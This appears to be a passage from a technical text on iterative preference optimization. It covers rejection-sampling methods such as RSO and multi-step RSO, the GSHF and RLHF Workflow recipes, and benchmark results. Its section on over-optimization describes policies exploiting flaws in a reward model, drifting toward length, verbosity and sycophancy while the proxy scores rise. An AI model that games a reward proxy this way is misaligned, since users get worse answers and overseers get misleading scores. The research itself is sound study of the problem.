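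RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the reward or adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes nothing. However, the model never trains on the responses it should avoid. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) directly tests this difference on a model that turns a language model's internal activations into text. Fine-tuning on only the preferred response of each pair improved the model marginally, while DPO on the full pairs improved it much more.

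### Statistical rejection sampling

Many papers call best-of-$n$ "rejection sampling", but in statistics the term means a way to draw samples from one distribution with the help of another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used the statistical version to choose training pairs for DPO. Their method, RSO, has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons. Liu and colleagues used a model that predicts which of two responses wins, and took the log-odds of beating a baseline response as the reward $r$.
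2. Draw responses from $\pi_0$ and accept each one with probability $\exp((r(x,a)-r_{\max})/\eta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward for the prompt.
3. Form pairs from the accepted responses, label them with the reward model and run DPO.

The accepted responses follow the Gibbs policy. The probability of drawing a response and accepting it is $\pi_0(a\mid x)\exp((r(x,a)-r_{\max})/\eta)$, which is proportional to $\pi_r(a\mid x)$. Summing over responses gives the overall acceptance rate,

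$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,a)-r_{\max}}{\eta}\Big).$$

As $\eta$ grows, the sampler accepts everything. As $\eta$ approaches zero, it accepts only the highest-scoring response, which is best-of-$n$.

Liu and colleagues argue that the pairs should come from the optimal policy because the aim is to estimate that policy. The likelihood does not require this, because in the linear model the estimate converges for any pairs that cover the necessary directions. Sampling near the optimal policy can still help, as it does in on-policy DPO, by making the estimate accurate on the responses that matter.

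The RSO experiments used a 770-million-parameter model and an 11-billion-parameter reward model. For each prompt, the sampler drew 64 candidates and kept 8, with $\eta=0.5$. The DPO loss used a weight of 0.05. The table gives win rates against reference texts according to a separate gold model. Human raters also compared the outputs of the three DPO variants side by side and chose the best.

| Method | Summaries: gold win rate (%) | Summaries: raters' choice (%) | Dialogue: gold win rate (%) | Dialogue: raters' choice (%) |
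|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, one round | 68.5 | – | 40.0 | – |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 76.1 | 21 | 36.1 | 15 |
| DPO on pseudo-labelled responses from $\pi_0$ | 78.1 | 10 | 58.7 | 22 |
| RSO | 82.2 | 48 | 59.2 | 31 |

In dialogue, almost all of the gain in gold-model score comes from using the model's own responses and pseudo-labels, and rejection sampling adds only half a point. In summarization, rejection sampling contributes more than the pseudo-labels. The human raters liked RSO best in both tasks. For summaries, they preferred ordinary DPO to the pseudo-labelled version, while the gold model scored the pseudo-labelled version higher.

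The number of candidates does not explain the result for summaries, because training on all 64 responses from $\pi_0$ gave a lower win rate (68.8%, with a language model as judge) than training on the 8 selected ones (71.9%). A sampler weight of 0.5 did best among 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so some regularization was better than always taking the top responses.

### Acceptance rates and multi-step RSO

Xiong and colleagues noticed that the acceptance rate can become extremely small. If typical responses score 1 below the best one and $\eta=0.1$, the rate is

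$$e^{-1/0.1}=e^{-10}\approx0.00005,$$

or one response in 22,000. A developer with 64 candidates would usually accept none. The implementation of RSO returns 8 anyway, because it replaces $r_{\max}$ with the highest reward among the remaining candidates. It accepts that top candidate with certainty, removes it from the list and continues. When the true acceptance rate is tiny, RSO therefore ends up choosing roughly the top 8 of 64, and the accepted responses no longer follow the Gibbs policy.

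Their remedy, multi-step RSO, approaches the target through a sequence of intermediate policies,

$$\pi_0\ \to\ \pi_0e^{r/\eta_1}\ \to\ \cdots\ \to\ \pi_0e^{r/\eta_N},\qquad \eta_N=\eta,$$

each normalized. At every step, the developer samples from the latest trained policy instead of $\pi_0$ and accepts responses for the next one. With $N=11$ equal steps in $1/\eta_i$, the acceptance rate for a gap of 1 is

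$$e^{-10/11}\approx0.40$$

per step. The rates of the individual steps always multiply to the single-step rate, since each is a ratio of successive normalizers up to a common factor. The figure of 0.40 is thus their geometric mean, and if the gap narrows as the policy improves, later steps accept more than earlier ones.

Splitting the path saves samples only because the developer trains a model after every step, eleven times in total. Accepting one response at each step takes about 2.5 candidates, or 27 over all eleven steps, compared with 22,000 in a single step. Without this training, each response would have to pass all eleven tests in a row, and the overall acceptance rate would again be $e^{-10}$.

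Multi-step RSO changes the policy that proposes responses but keeps the final target, $\pi_0e^{r/\eta}$. By contrast, repeatedly resetting the reference at a constant KL weight moves the target further from $\pi_0$ in every round.

In the experiments, Xiong and colleagues took only three steps, with DPO weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An exact sampler on this path would accept 14%, 26% and 0.1% of responses with a gap of 1, so the last step would remain a bottleneck. They avoided this by using a weight of 3 in the sampler, which accepts 72% of such responses. The implemented method is therefore closer to repeated DPO on the model's own pseudo-labelled responses than to exact sampling from the intermediate policies.

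### The simulations of Xiong and colleagues

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues compared these methods using a 3-billion-parameter model, Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, on the prompts of Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13B, both to label the comparisons and to score the results. Each method used 77,000 labelled comparisons. The offline methods had all of them at the start, while the hybrid version of GSHF began with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 in two further rounds, pairing responses from its current policy with responses from $\pi_0$. It pooled all the data and restarted training from $\pi_0$ each time.

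| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on a different prompt set | Gold win rate against DPO (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63 | 240 |
| Hybrid GSHF with DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67 | 263 |

The equal label budgets make this a fairer test of fresh data than experiments in which every round adds labels. Spreading the same number of labels over three rounds raised the gold reward by 0.52. The curves of reward against KL divergence also improved from round to round, so the gain did not come only from moving further from $\pi_0$.

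Multi-step RSO achieved 0.44 of that 0.52 without any fresh labels. The remaining 0.08 may be noise, since Xiong and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. GPT-4, judging 100 prompts per comparison, favored the hybrid method more clearly on the original prompts, where it scored 65% against DPO and multi-step RSO scored 57%. On the other prompt set, the paper's summary gives 59% for the hybrid method and 60% for multi-step RSO, but the wins and ties it lists for the hybrid method imply only 52%.

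Responses also grew longer, with the average length in the hybrid method rising from 161 in the first round to 243 and then 263. Xiong and colleagues think this may account for part of the gain in reward, because many preference models give detailed responses higher scores. Length cannot explain the result for multi-step RSO, whose responses were as long as those of DPO. The scores also don't fit the theory's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the average scores differ by as much as 2.4.

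A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-SFT, with best-of-8 as the enhancer and three rounds of 20,000 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, the final model had a win rate of 30.5%, or 24.2% after the benchmark's correction for length. The method overtook offline DPO and RAFT in the second round. A later version reached 34.8% with length correction, but it used a stronger reward model and different prompts, so this gain does not measure the effect of the algorithm.

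Neither experiment used the uncertainty-maximizing enhancer for which the theorem holds. In the 3-billion-parameter runs, the second response came from $\pi_0$, and the larger run used best-of-8. Xiong and colleagues didn't compare these choices with two ordinary samples from the current policy. Their results support collecting comparisons in rounds, but cannot show whether deliberate exploration adds anything.

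### The RLHF Workflow recipe

Dong and colleagues (2024) turned the loop into an open recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They first trained a reward model on a wide mixture of public comparisons and then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. Score them with the reward model and pair the best of 8 with the worst of 8, dropping pairs of identical responses.
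3. Run DPO for two epochs on all pairs so far, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\pi_0$ as the reference. Start from the weights of the last round.

Starting from the latest weights instead of $\pi_0$ halved the training time with no observed loss of quality. According to the paper, best–worst pairing has the same guarantee as GSHF because it maximizes the difference between the two policies. But the theorem measures that difference by uncertainty, while the recipe ranks responses by reward. Two responses can have very different rewards because they differ along a feature direction that the data already cover well, where uncertainty is low.

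The recipe raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% for the starting model to 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests stayed close to those of the starting model or improved. The choice of reward model had an even larger effect than iteration:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | Average length on Arena-Hard |
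|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | – |
| Three rounds, their reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Three rounds, their reward model with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| Three rounds, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

With UltraRM-13B as the reward model, three rounds of the loop scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. UltraRM-13B's scores correlate more strongly with response length (0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 for the other reward model), and its training data covered reasoning less well. The length penalty improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on the other, which doesn't correct for length.

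Relative to human preferences, all 60,000 pairs carry pseudo-labels, so no later round can correct a mistake in the reward model.

### Over-optimization across rounds

Such mistakes matter because training exploits them. In over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a form of over-optimization that the scores may not show, in which too much training makes a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid.

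*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, examines whether fresh labels solve the problem. Wolf et al. ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and small reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts per round. In each round they retrained the reward model and optimized the policy with PPO, mostly over eight random seeds.

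The gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed with every round. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model in KL divergence. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained at the end.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. A reward model trained on only the newest batch still did much better than the one from the first round, although both trained on the same amount of data, so fresh responses help even without extra labels. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did worse than pooling when the models were small, but came close when they were larger.

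Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust choice of starting weights. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Dong and colleagues (2024) continued from the last weights without this problem, but they kept $\pi_0$ as the reference policy for the KL penalty and used a much larger $\eta$.

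The KL weight in Wolf and colleagues' experiments was only 0.0001. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at weight $\eta$ has a KL divergence of at most $1/\eta$, because the penalty cannot exceed the gain in reward. At $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 10, so the collapse at a divergence of 200 is far outside the range the theory describes for a substantial penalty.

### Later rounds in recent work

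Developers still train specialized models this way. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of another model, uses two rounds of DPO. The second round uses new pairs from the first-round model, which also becomes the reference model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* runs up to six rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. Gains were large in the first few rounds and much smaller in later ones, while repetition within the outputs increased. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* therefore selects the checkpoint by validation instead of taking the last one, as GSHF prescribes.

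Other recent runs got worse after two or three rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Using an average of earlier models as the reference raised the third-round figure to 31.6%, and learning the weights for that average raised it to 38.8%. *BideDPO* (2025), a method for image generation, improved for three rounds and declined slightly in the fourth. *BideDPO* suggests that the model may have begun to fit the quirks of the automatic scorer, and that preferred and rejected images may have become too similar to be informative.

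Repeated DPO can do damage that benchmark scores don't show. When Roe and colleagues used it to amplify a personality trait, coherence fell less than with their other training methods, but the model's sentences became drastically shorter.
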